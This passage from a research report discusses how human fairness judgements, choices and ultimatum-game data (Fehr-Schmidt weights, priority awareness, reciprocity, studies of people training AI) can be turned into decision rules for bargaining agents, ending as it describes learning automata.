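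Researchers can get c\* from judgements and estimate γ from choices. A program that predicts what people will give needs both. A program meant to follow the norm needs only c\*, because giving it a typical person's γ would make it fall short of the norm as that person does.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. Suppose the delivery company hires people to label a thousand past offers so that a program can learn to recognise unfair ones. It could ask whether each driver received less than 30% of the money, or whether each offer was unfair. The question about 30% is easier and will probably get more consistent answers. But if the company then treats every offer below 30% as unfair, the program will learn to classify as unfair an offer of $25 to a driver who asked for $25 because the job was on his way home. A person asked to judge the fairness of that offer would probably excuse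 it. When labellers answer the 30% question, they only describe the offers, and the judgement about fairness comes from whoever set the 30% limit.

### Choices that train a machine

People choose differently when they know that a machine will learn from their choices. This complicates the use of choices as evidence, although they seem firmer than judgements because people bear their consequences. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people accepted or refused offers in the ultimatum game. The researchers told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make offers. Those people changed their answers to train the AI to be fair, whether or not they could directly benefit. According to WashU's account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200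 to 300 people.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) had already reported two experiments of this kind. In one, 213 participants each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

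Participants who were training an AI refused more of the $1 to $3 offers, which the researchers classed as unfair, than other participants did. They refused offers of $4 to $6 about as often as the others. The difference on the unfair offers, converted from the reported test statistic, was roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not large.

Perhaps they were only trying to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran another experiment with an extra group, whose answers would train an AI that only other participants would meet. This group refused unfair offers about as often as the people training an AI for themselves. Both groups refused more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations using the same conversion, and were also somewhat more likely to refuse $4.

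Other versions of the study gave similar results. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes one in which no participant would ever meet the trained AI. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that in another, the researchers removed the webcam picture in case people were behaving well because they felt watched. The similar results make it less likely that feeling watched explains the behaviour, but they don't rule it out, because participants still knew that somebody was using their answers.

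Most surprisingly, the change lasted. Participants came back two or three days later, learned that they were no longer training anything, and kept answering as they had in the first session. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. That is possible, although a single session of about five minutes is a short time to form one. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, or the first session may have made them think about which offers they would accept. Whatever the reason, a company can't get ordinary choices from its trainers just by telling them that the training is over.

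Why people do this is less clear. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three further experiments to find out. This time the AI was learning to *respond* to offers, and in a follow-up session it would face offers from either the participants themselves or other people. This reverses the financial incentive. Someone who teaches the AI to accept $1 can later offer it $1 and keep $9, so accepting a low offer earns them money both now and later.

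Participants refused unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The refusals count against the idea that participants were calculating how to earn the most money. They are weaker evidence against deliberation, because someone could think carefully, decide that nobody should have to accept $1 out of $10, and refuse for that reason.

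The sums were also tiny. In the 2023 experiments, participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Refusing a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average over 24 rounds. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake. A driver deciding whether to give up $28 to improve the company's program might well behave differently.

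Responsibility seems to matter as well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), participants' decisions also trained an algorithm, but the researchers varied how much influence each person had on it. When they diluted that influence, the share of selfish decisions rose, although the incentives had not changed. So people who know they are one of a million sources of data may not make the extra effort for fairness that participants made in the Treiman experiments. Nobody can calculate the net effect from these studies because their designs differ, but it would be rash to assume that knowing about the training always makes people fairer.

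The change in behaviour directly affects estimates of α. Suppose a woman normally accepts $3 out of $10 and refuses $2. Her α is then between 0.33 and 0.75. While training an AI, she refuses $3 and accepts $4, which implies an α between 0.75 and 2. Her estimated dislike of being behind has risen, perhaps several times over, but her feelings about it may not have changed, because she has started to use refusals to send a message.

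Whether that makes the data worse depends on what they are for. If the delivery company uses the answers drivers gave as trainers to predict which offers they will accept, it will offer more than it needs to. If the company wants to know what offers the drivers think a program *should* make, those answers may be better evidence than ordinary acceptances, since a driver who needs the money may accept $10 without considering it fair. Such answers are still an imprecise way to tell an AI what to offer. Treiman and colleagues didn't explain to participants how the AI would learn, so a participant who refused $3 could not know whether the AI would respond by offering more.

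In an example Treiman gave GovTech, people who know they are training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. But she suggested that a car that always stops at yellow lights could be more dangerous in a city where most drivers run short ones. A designer might reasonably want to know how people think a car should behave at a yellow light, but the car also has to predict what the driver behind it will do.

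### Instructing a representative

Participants who train an AI by refusing offers instruct it only indirectly. People can also give explicit instructions by programming an agent to bargain for them. In several studies, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch compared acting through such agents with acting directly. Their *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* reports that delegating decisions to agents increases fairness. Mell, Lucas and Gratch likewise summarise earlier work as showing that people may be more inclined to be fair when they negotiate through artificial representatives than when they negotiate directly.

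Two comparisons are easy to confuse. One is between programming an agent and acting directly, and the other is between facing somebody's agent and facing that person. Treiman and colleagues cite de Melo's work for the second comparison, saying that people treat agents that decide on somebody's behalf more fairly than they treat that person. A company that wants to know what rules its customers would give a shopping agent needs the first comparison.

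As the title of *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) suggests, an α estimated from face-to-face bargaining may not suit a representative. It may describe how the owner bargains in person but not what the owner would have told the representative to do. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to bargaining. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behaviour when people delegate to artificial agents in a game where a group must together contribute enough to avoid a loss for everyone. However, its survey of other experiments finds that results appear to depend on the context of the interaction.

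Instructions may be fairer than choices because people write them in advance and all together. Somebody who programs an agent for the ultimatum game has to decide what it should do with every offer from $0 to $10 before a real offer of $1 has insulted them or one of $3 has tempted them. They can also see all their answers side by side. A rule that accepts $2 but demands $8 from others looks worse when both decisions are on one form than when a person makes them a week apart.

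Even so, a person's instructions are not necessarily their "real" values. Mell and colleagues found that people who interact with an artificial agent may change which negotiating tactics and norms they endorse, often dramatically. They also warn that such endorsements vary widely and may be easy to manipulate. If the company gives its customers a form that already says "offer $30", many will probably leave it unchanged, and the company will learn little about what they would have written on a blank form.

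Instructions are also one-sided. Owners decide what the agent should do for them, and may have good reason to make the agent sound tougher than they feel, as Ana would if the company's program could read her settings. Their instructions are therefore good evidence of how to act on their behalf, but poor evidence of how to divide something fairly between them and someone else.

### Whose answer counts

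A stakeholder is someone whose own payoff depends on the division, and a spectator is an impartial person who decides for others. In Niszczota and Antoniou's study, the people who rated splits were spectators, because they had no share in the £10 and could earn a bonus only by predicting other people's ratings. In Treiman and colleagues' study, the people who refused offers were stakeholders, even when they were training an AI for others, because each refusal could cost them money.

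Spectators have no reason to favour one side, unlike the plaintiffs and defendants in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment. Their judgements are therefore useful when a program divides money between Ana and Ben and keeps none. But spectators may know very little about the work. Someone who has never delivered a parcel may consider $50 each fair without knowing that one of the jobs involves four flights of stairs.

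A designer can reduce stakeholders' bias by having them choose a rule before they know which position they will occupy, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. The designer can also let them vote once they know their positions. The same people may choose different rules under the two methods. Suppose the company has $90 for three drivers. One rule gives two drivers $40 each and the third $10. The other gives each driver $30. If the drivers know who would get what, the unequal rule wins by two votes to one. If each driver has an equal chance of occupying any of the three positions, both rules pay $30 on average, and a driver who dislikes risk will choose the equal one.

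A driver's choice behind the veil may reflect a dislike of risk rather than a view about fairness. A completely selfish driver who dislikes risk also chooses $30 for certain over a one-in-three risk of getting only $10. A researcher can partly separate these motives by offering the same driver the same gamble with nobody else involved. The vote's weakness is that it counts how many people gain from a rule and ignores how much the others lose. If the unequal rule paid $44, $44 and $2, it would still win by two to one.

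### Preferences and mistakes

Researchers often collect choices in the hope that a computer can work out the values behind them. One technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function, a score for outcomes, that would explain the recorded behaviour. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applies it to altruism in an online cooking game. Two cooks work at separate stoves, and one can help the other by putting onions on a bridge between the kitchens. Each participant first plays as the cook who can help. In the second round they switch sides, and a computer-controlled cook either helps or ignores them, at random. They then return to their original side to test whether being helped makes people more helpful.

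A participant who leaves the bridge empty may not care about the other cook, may be too busy with their own soup, or may not have understood what the bridge is for. Programming a computer to treat this behaviour as indifference means assuming that the participant understood the game and was paying attention.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this problem is general, and that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors. In their model, a person has a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person decides, including bad habits, anger and slips. The person's behaviour is then p(R), and a researcher who sees it has to recover both p and R.

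Suppose Ana (α = 0.6) refuses $20 out of $100. At least three explanations fit:

- Ana dislikes being behind and decides rationally. Accepting is worth −16 to her, refusing is worth 0, and she picks the higher number.
- Ana wants only money, but any offer below $27.27 makes her so angry that she refuses it and acts against her own interests.
- Ana *likes* being behind, so that accepting is worth +16 to her, but she always picks the option she values least.

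All three explanations predict the same response to every possible offer, so watching Ana refuse more offers would not show which is correct. But each implies a different instruction for a program acting on her behalf. If Ana dislikes being behind, the program should refuse the $20. If anger is making her lose money, it should accept. If she likes being behind, it should hold out for an offer of nothing.

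More generally, for any reward function, however strange, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour that the researcher observed. So the behaviour by itself rules out no reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because "Ana picks the highest value of U" and "Ana picks the lowest value of −U" are almost equally simple, even though the first makes her sensible and the second makes her perverse.

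Ana's refusals provide no evidence against the explanation that she is trying to do as badly as possible by her own standards. We reject it because of what we already assume about people. Deciding between a preference for fairness and a fit of anger is harder, because many people would call the same refusal principled on one day and foolish on another. The company could sensibly ask Ana the next morning whether she stands by her decision, much as the adviser in Bell and colleagues' account would. But this only helps if someone makes a further assumption, that her calm answers reflect what she wants better than her angry ones do.

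The research on training shows how easily researchers can make such assumptions without noticing. Treiman and colleagues warn that an AI trained on people's choices can perpetuate their biases, and their 2025 paper contrasts refusing unfair offers with making optimal decisions. Refusing an offer of $2 is a bias if people want only money, but it may be the right decision if they also want to avoid unfair treatment. The experiments can't determine which description is correct, because participants press the same key in either case.

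Researchers can still learn something about what people want from their choices, given ordinary assumptions about human beings. If designers state those assumptions, other people have a chance to object to them. A designer who only needs to predict whether Ana will refuse doesn't have to decide which of the three explanations is right, because they all lead to the same prediction.

The table matches each kind of evidence to a use. A designer who uses evidence from one row for a purpose in another should have a reason to think it is valid for that purpose.

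| Evidence | Use it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Choices by people who don't know that a machine will learn from them | Predicting the same people in similar situations; imitating them, if they are worth copying | Treating a mistake, or acceptance out of need, as a preference |
| Choices by people who know that they are training a machine | Finding out how they want the machine to behave | Using them to predict ordinary choices |
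| Instructions to one's own agent | Setting the objective of an agent that acts for that person | Treating one side's demands as a fair division |
| Spectators' ratings of what is appropriate | Setting limits on offers; dividing money between other people | Mistaking guesses about the norm for private beliefs |
| Labels that only describe an offer | Supplying facts to a rule that somebody has already justified | Mistaking the description for a judgement |
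| Choices behind a veil of ignorance | Choosing a general rule before people know their positions | Mistaking dislike of risk for concern about fairness |
| Votes by stakeholders | Choosing between rules that already protect the minority | Ignoring how much the losing side loses |

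## Choosing a fairness model and fitting it to people

A designer who has decided whose choices or judgements to rely on still needs a formula to turn them into a rule. The Fehr-Schmidt function measures fairness only by the gaps between payoffs. Its main alternatives also include who needs the money more, whether the other side could have been more generous, or how much everyone receives in total. Any of these additions can change how a program responds to the same offer.

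### When some people should get more

De Jong and colleagues encountered the limits of equal shares while designing a system to fetch goods in a storage facility. They wanted to judge the system by a human standard instead of average waiting time, so they gave 50 faculty members and students a problem. A shop keeps one item at point A and another at point B, and a robot waits on the line between them. Customers want the item at A with probability 0.6 and the item at B with probability 0.4. The respondents had to place the robot so that "all customers will be satisfied".

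The average wait is shortest with the robot at A. Suppose the line is 2 units long and the customers wait at its middle. A robot that starts a units from A travels a units to fetch the item there and 1 more to deliver it, so A's customers wait a + 1. B's customers wait 3 − a. The average is 0.6(a + 1) + 0.4(3 − a), or 1.8 + 0.2a, which is lowest when a = 0. But 45 of the 50 respondents did not put the robot at A. Most put it between 0.6 and 0.8 units away, and 0.6 was the most common choice. When the item at A became more popular, they moved the robot closer, but they put it at A only when customers were very likely to request that item.

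De Jong and colleagues call minimising the average wait the rational solution, which seems a little unfair to the 45. Moving the robot from A to 0.6 raises the average wait only from 1.8 to 1.92 and cuts the wait for B's customers from 3 to 2.4. Somebody told to satisfy *all* customers has good reason to accept the slightly longer average wait.

Inequity aversion doesn't explain the answers either. It ignores how popular each item is, so it puts the robot in the middle. De Jong and colleagues therefore proposed a model called priority awareness, which replaces each agent's payoff xᵢ with a perceived payoff:

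x̂ᵢ = (wᵢ / pᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) · xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the agent's priority and wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives it. A higher priority makes a given payoff look smaller to the agent, so a high-priority agent needs more to be satisfied. The perceived payoffs then replace the real ones in the Fehr-Schmidt function.

For the robot, they treat each group of customers as one agent whose priority is the probability of its request. They define the payoffs as 3 − a for A's customers and 1 + a for B's, which is 4 minus the wait in both cases. With full weight on priorities (w = 1), the fair position makes the perceived payoffs equal:

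(3 − a) / 0.6 = (1 + a) / 0.4

Multiplying out gives 1.2 − 0.4a = 0.6 + 0.6a, so a = 0.6, the respondents' favourite position. A lower w moves the robot towards the middle. At w = 0.5, for example, a is about 0.73.

Nothing about waiting in a shop determines the 4 in the payoff, which weakens this match as evidence for the model. If the payoff were 5 minus the wait, the same calculation would put the robot at 0.4, and if it were 3 minus the wait, at 0.8. Money has a natural zero, so the model is better justified when it divides money.

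A larger survey tested the idea with imaginary money. Students and staff from three faculties of the University of Maastricht submitted 170 questionnaires about the ultimatum game, 160 of them usable. They stated what they would offer and accept when dividing €10, €1,000 or €100,000, first without any information about the other player, and then for a player ten times poorer or ten times richer than themselves. Respondents offered poorer partners more and richer partners less, even though a poorer player could hardly afford to refuse a low offer. With €10 to divide, the average offer was about 65% to a poorer partner, 45% to an equal one and 30% to a richer one. With €100,000, it was about 45%, 25% and 15%.

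De Jong and colleagues also give the median offer as 50% in all three cases, which can't be right for every amount. If half of the respondents had offered a richer partner at least 50%, the average could not have been 15%. Perhaps they mean the most common offer.

The paper argues that the imaginary stakes did no harm because the answers resembled those in earlier experiments with real money. That is reassuring for stakes of €10 but not €100,000, because universities don't run experiments with that much real money. Respondents could also be generous to the poor without giving up any real money. The survey is decent evidence that people at one Dutch university think need should count, but weak evidence of how much money they would give up to act on that belief.

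The Fehr-Schmidt function can't produce offers above half, because such an offer costs the proposer money and leaves them with less than the other player. Priority awareness allows these offers. For example, if the poorer player has priority 4, the richer has priority 1 and w = 1, an 80–20 split in the poorer player's favour looks equal to both. The priorities need to be chosen carefully, because when w = 0.5 their size matters as well as their ratio. Priorities of 4 and 1 then make a split of about 62–38 look equal, while priorities of 0.8 and 0.2 make it about 73–27.

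A company that used this model would also need to know each driver's priority. De Jong and colleagues assume that priorities are true and that all agents know them. They mention cryptographic techniques that let agents calculate their utilities without revealing their priorities, but hiding a priority does not verify it, and a driver who gets more by claiming to be poor has a reason to lie. Someone also has to decide what counts as a priority, since the formula works with wealth, popularity or even the price of a stamp.

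### Intentions, totals and the worst-off

People also care about how an unequal division came about. De Jong and colleagues report that in some ultimatum experiments, responders punished an offer more when the proposer had chosen it than when a dice roll had determined it. Responders also rejected offers of 20% much less often when the proposer's only alternative was to give away 80%. The money offered was the same in each comparison, so inequity aversion predicts no difference. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity does predict one, because it holds that people judge how kind an action was by both its consequences and the intention behind it, then reward kindness or punish unkindness.

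Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, give a two-player formula that includes reciprocity. With this report's signs for α and β, it comes to

Uᵢ = (1 − λ) · xᵢ + λ · xⱼ

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the other person's payoff. It starts at β when player i is ahead and at −α when player i is behind, exactly as in the Fehr-Schmidt function. If the other player has just been kind, θ (theta) is added to it, and if the other player has been unkind, δ (delta) is subtracted. Nunnari and Pozzi print the minus sign in front of δ but then describe people who punish as having a *negative* δ. A programmer who followed both would build an agent that is nicer to people who treat it badly.

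A reciprocal agent needs much more information than an inequity-averse one. It has to know what else the proposer could have offered. In the full theories, as Chhabra and colleagues point out, it also needs beliefs about what the proposer believed. This is awkward when the proposer is a program, because a program may have no intentions, and any it has are probably those of the company that wrote it. A designer could have the agent check only whether a better offer was available.

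Reciprocity can also gradually disappear from a group. In the evolutionary models that de Jong and colleagues survey, players tend to copy whoever earns the most. A player who contributes to the public good but leaves the costly punishing to others earns more than one who does both. Players therefore stop punishing, and free riders take over. In some models, punishment survives if players can also stay out of the game. A marketplace where owners can change their programs' settings could have the same problem, because each owner saves money by letting other people's programs do the punishing.

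Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin took a different direction in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). In the part of their model that deals only with outcomes, a person values their own money, the total and the payoff of whoever is worst off:

Uᵢ = (1 − k) · xᵢ + k · [μ · (lowest payoff) + (1 − μ) · (sum of all payoffs)]

The weight k is how much the person cares about the group, and μ (mu) is how much of that concern goes to the worst-off. De Jong and colleagues cite this work as showing that people often care more about raising everyone's payoff than about reducing differences.

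Suppose Ana will earn $50 for a job whatever happens, and her program can let another driver earn either $50 or $90. With the Fehr-Schmidt function, the program chooses $50 for any α above zero. With the Charness-Rabin formula, it chooses $90 unless k is 0 or μ is 1. Denying someone $40 when this helps nobody is hard to justify, and inequity aversion seems least suitable as a rule for programs in cases like this.

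The Charness-Rabin formula also works for a program that divides money between other people and keeps none. The designer sets k to 1 and leaves the program's own payoff of zero out of the list of payoffs. When Ana and Ben share a fixed $100, the total doesn't change, so only the lower payoff affects the choice, and the program gives each of them $50.

### One offer, four answers

Suppose another driver, Carl, proposes sharing a $100 job with Ana, with $75 for him and $25 for her. If Ana's program refuses, neither gets anything. Carl is much poorer than Ana, and everyone accepts that this gives him three times her priority. Each model in the table uses one plausible set of weights, and refusing is worth 0 in every model.

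| Model | Value of accepting | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (α = 0.6) | 25 − 0.6 × 50 = −5 | Refuse |
| Priority awareness (α = 0.6, w = 1) | Perceived payoffs of 25 and 75/3 = 25, so 25 | Accept |
| Reciprocity alone (δ = 0.6, α = β = 0) | 1.6 × 25 − 0.6 × 75 = −5 if Carl could have offered more; 25 if he couldn't | Depends on Carl's options |
| Total and worst-off (k = μ = 0.5) | 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × (12.5 + 50) = 43.75 | Accept |

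The last agent would also accept $1, because accepting any offer increases Ana's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. This makes it easy to exploit. Charness and Rabin's full model has a reciprocity term, which an agent that bargains with strangers needs.

None of these verdicts follows from the laboratory evidence alone. If Ana wants her program to discourage stingy offers, reciprocity is the best fit, because refusing an offer from somebody who had no choice discourages nothing. If she thinks poorer drivers should get more, she needs something like priority awareness. For a program that divides money between other people, concern for the total and the worst-off is easier to defend than a dislike of gaps between payoffs. Inequity aversion needs the least information, only the payoffs, which may be the main reason designers use it so often.

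### Measuring α and β

After choosing the Fehr-Schmidt function, a designer needs to find its weights. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) shows how to do this for individual people. In the study, 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, played four games for real money, each starting from £20.

For α, they used the ultimatum game. Each participant saw all 21 whole-pound offers from £0 to £20 and accepted or refused each one. Suppose the smallest offer somebody accepts is £s, and that accepting it is worth about as much to them as refusing. Then s − α(20 − 2s) = 0, which gives

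α = s / (20 − 2s)

A person who accepts £5 but nothing lower has an α of about 0.5. The estimate rises to 2 for someone whose minimum is £8 and to 4.5 for someone whose minimum is £9. At £10 the formula divides by zero. Near an even split, a difference of £1 can therefore more than double the estimate, and a few participants with high minimums can dominate an average.

The ordinary dictator game is not much use for β, since it only shows whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco and colleagues instead asked participants to choose, 21 times, between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and an equal payoff for both. The equal payoff rose from £0 each to £20 each. A participant who switches to the equal payoff at £x each is roughly indifferent there, so 20 − 20β = x and

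β = 1 − x/20

On average, participants switched at about £11 each, which corresponds to a β of 0.45, but they varied widely. Two participants chose nothing for either person over £20 for themselves alone, which puts their β at 1 or more. About one in ten never switched, so they chose £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person even when both could have had £20.

Blanco and colleagues dropped eleven participants (15%) from the analysis because their answers had no single switching point or no single lowest acceptable offer. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a company can't exclude drivers who answer this way.

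Blanco and colleagues then tested whether these weights predicted behaviour in the other two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which a second player responds to the first. If the first player cooperates, the second can either cooperate, which gives them £14 each, or defect, which gives the second player £17 and the first £7. Cooperating is then worth 14 to the second player and defecting is worth 17 − 10β, so every second player with a β above 0.3 should cooperate.

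The model predicted the behaviour of the group fairly well but often failed for individuals. A model can correctly predict that 40 out of 60 people will cooperate and still be wrong about which 40. The delivery company's weights could therefore be good enough to forecast how many drivers will refuse an offer, but the company should not expect an α from one situation to describe what Ana will do in another.

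### A population on paper

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed a population of four types instead of measuring individuals, and chose the types to be consistent with ultimatum experiments. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Anything | Nothing |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | Nothing |
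| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33.3% | Half |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44.4% | Half |

In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors used only two types, with 60% of people selfish (α = β = 0) and 40% strongly inequity-averse (α = 2, β = 0.6).

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected to this and much else. Shaked (2006) had already questioned how much the theory explains, in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the work on inequity aversion as a case study of why their field should tighten its standards. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it, and of claiming more than the ultimatum data could support.

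In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had used the same two types in all three contract papers mainly because four types made the mathematics very tedious. They said those papers were not meant to test either the theory or the four-type population, and that they had never claimed the ultimatum data pointed to a single distribution. They also defended simple models that get averages right. In one contract experiment, employers offered a wage, workers chose their effort, and employers could then pay a voluntary bonus. The two-type model predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the actual averages were 15.0 and 5.2. But it underpredicted the average bonus, which was 10.4 rather than 6.2. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the model predicts individual behaviour less well.

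In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. The dispute was partly about scientific conduct, which a designer can ignore. But Fehr and Schmidt themselves say that many different distributions fit the ultimatum data, so the 30% and the 10% are convenient assumptions that nobody should program into an agent as facts about people.

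The choice between the two versions can greatly change what drivers are offered. Suppose the delivery company knows nothing about an individual driver and wants to maximise its expected profit on a $100 job. With the four-type population, it should offer $34, because 90% of drivers accept and it keeps $66, for an average profit of $59.40. With the two-type population, which saved economists some algebra, it should offer $40, which everybody accepts, for a profit of $60. But an offer of $1 would earn almost as much, an average of $59.40, because 60% of drivers accept and the company keeps $99. If 61% of drivers in the two-type population were selfish instead of 60%, the best offer would be $1.

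### What forty articles found

Nunnari and Pozzi have since collected 289 estimates of the weights from 40 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Counting the more precise estimates more heavily, they put the average α at 0.467, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.302 and 0.642. They put the average β at 0.331, with the same probability that it lies between 0.266 and 0.396. These averages are much better starting points than the invented population, but the individual estimates differ a lot.

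The unweighted median α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates of α are zero or negative. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had been more likely to publish some results than others, but correcting for this anyway changes the averages to 0.340 for α and 0.400 for β. The smallest offer a typical driver accepts on a $100 job is $25 with the main estimate of α, $21 with the corrected one and $10 with the median.

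The correction also makes β larger than α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Of the 140 cases where a study estimated both weights, α was larger in only about 40%. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 68% of the participants who made choices had a β above their α. De Jong and colleagues recommend setting α above β in artificial agents, but a designer who wants to describe people should estimate both weights from data without assuming which is larger.

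The type of experiment also affects the estimates, with α higher and β lower when people respond to another player's moves than when they simply choose between divisions. α may be higher because a responder who refuses a low offer is partly punishing the proposer, which the Fehr-Schmidt function can only represent through α. If so, a program that uses an α estimated from ultimatum games will be too hostile in situations where nobody has behaved badly.

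### Why the average person is a bad model

An average can be useless as a rule even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose half of a company's customers have β = 0.3 and the other half have β = 0.7. In the dictator game, the first group keeps everything and the second gives away half. A dictator with the average β of 0.5 would be indifferent among all gifts from nothing to half, which describes neither group. The average gift is 25%, which nobody in either group would choose.

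The four-type population has the same problem with α. Its average α is 0.85, and a driver with that weight would accept $32 out of $100. A program that treated everybody as average would offer $32 and predict no refusals, but 40% of drivers would refuse, because the two types with the highest α want at least $34. Averaging fails here because, under the formula, a small difference in α can change a driver's response from accepting to refusing.

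To predict how a group will respond, a designer should therefore keep the whole distribution and calculate each type's response separately. But a program that has to treat everyone the same way still needs a single rule, and the distribution doesn't determine what that rule should be.

### Differences between societies

The average offer in the ultimatum game also depends on where people play it. Chhabra and colleagues cite figures from small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, where mean offers ranged from about 26% in the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% in Lamalera, Indonesia. De Jong and colleagues note that the purely selfish outcome hardly ever appeared in any culture. But the Fehr-Schmidt function cannot describe a society whose average offer is 58%, because no values of α and β make offering more than half the best choice. A designer would need a different model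 for Lamalera.

Smaller differences appear between richer countries. Nunnari and Pozzi found that participants in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey were more averse to being ahead than participants in the United States and northern Europe. Ingvild Almås and colleagues asked people in 60 countries to act as spectators and redistribute earnings between two workers. Their experiments vary whether luck or performance caused the inequality and whether redistribution costs anything. People disagree about how much these factors should matter, within countries as well as between them. The Fehr-Schmidt function leaves out the cause of the inequality.

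### One rule or several

A company that works in several countries could use one rule for everybody, such as a $34 floor for every driver. This is easy to explain and check, and Ben gets as much as Ana. But in the four-type population, one driver in ten would refuse $34, and the company would have to pay $45 to satisfy everyone.

It could instead use a different rule for each group. If drivers in one country expect more than drivers in another, local rules would cause fewer refusals. But the same reasoning lets the company pay a group less because its members have learned to expect less. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose tests that would expose this. They define a protected attribute as a characteristic that should not disadvantage an agent, such as nationality in this example, and adapt three tests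 from research on bias in machine learning:

- Under demographic parity, two drivers who differ only in nationality should expect the same earnings.
- Under counterfactual fairness, a driver's expected earnings should stay the same if the designer changes only the nationality and runs the system again.
- Under conditional statistical parity, the comparison covers only drivers who share a legitimate characteristic, such as having a van.

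Country-specific offers for the same work would fail the first two tests, and also the third unless the company could give a legitimate reason for the difference. La Malfa and colleagues leave others to decide which reasons are legitimate, and they have not yet tried the tests in experiments. Their measure of how far a system departs from demographic parity adds up the differences between pairs of agents, so opposite differences can cancel out. If one foreign driver expects $10 more than her local counterpart and another expects $10 less than his, the measure is zero, although neither pair passes the test. A company should therefore check each pair separately instead of relying on the total.

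A rule for each user avoids stereotypes about groups, but it relies on individual weights, which transfer poorly from one game to another and may also change over time. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) reports that people can acquire an aversion to inequality by learning what others prefer. An α measured in January may therefore not describe the same driver in June, especially if she has dealt with other people's programs in the meantime. Individual settings suit an agent that represents one person, but they can't settle a division between two users with different weights.

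The remaining option is a vote. A vote, unlike an average, always picks a rule that some people want. In the example with two groups of customers, the result would be nothing or half, depending on which group is larger, rather than the 25% that nobody chose. But drivers who vote on the minimum offer have an incentive to pick the highest one that won't make the company leave, whatever they think is fair. The company could instead ask people with no stake in the jobs to choose the minimum, and let each driver instruct a personal agent about offers above it. The minimum would then protect Ben even if he never learned to ask for more, and Ana could still hold out for $40.

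## From a fitted model to a decision rule: bargaining agents

A designer who has chosen the Fehr-Schmidt function and estimated α and β still has to turn them into an offer. Usually, a program searches for the offer with the highest utility, and this search affects the result. People playing the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the money on average. When de Jong and colleagues gave a learning program the function economists use to describe such people, it offered about 28%.

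### How the 2008 agents learned

They built their agents from a simple learning program called a continuous action learning automaton, which suits problems where an action can be any number, such as a sum of money. The automaton stores two numbers. One is μ (mu), the amount it currently demands, and the other is σ (sigma), which sets how widely it experiments around that amount. In the two-player ultimatum game only the proposer learns. The responder follows a fixed rule and refuses any split that gives it a utility below 0. Each round has four steps:

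1. The automaton picks two demands. One is μ itself, and the other, x, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. The game pays out for each demand. If $100 is at stake and the proposer demands $55, the responder gets $45.
3. The Fehr-Schmidt function converts the payoffs into utilities. If the responder's utility is negative, the responder refuses and both players' utilities become 0.
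4. The automaton compares the utilities of its two demands and adjusts μ and σ.

Writing u(x) and u(μ) for those two utilities, the adjustments are

μ ← μ + η · [(u(x) − u(μ)) / σ] · [(x − μ) / σ]

σ ← σ + η · [(u(x) − u(μ)) / σ] · [((x − μ) / σ)² − 1] − ηK(σ − σₘᵢₙ)

The learning rate η is 0.05, and K is 0.1. K pulls σ down towards its minimum, σₘᵢₙ = 0.00001, so the automaton gradually stops experimenting. When σ falls below σₘᵢₙ, the divisions use σₘᵢₙ instead.

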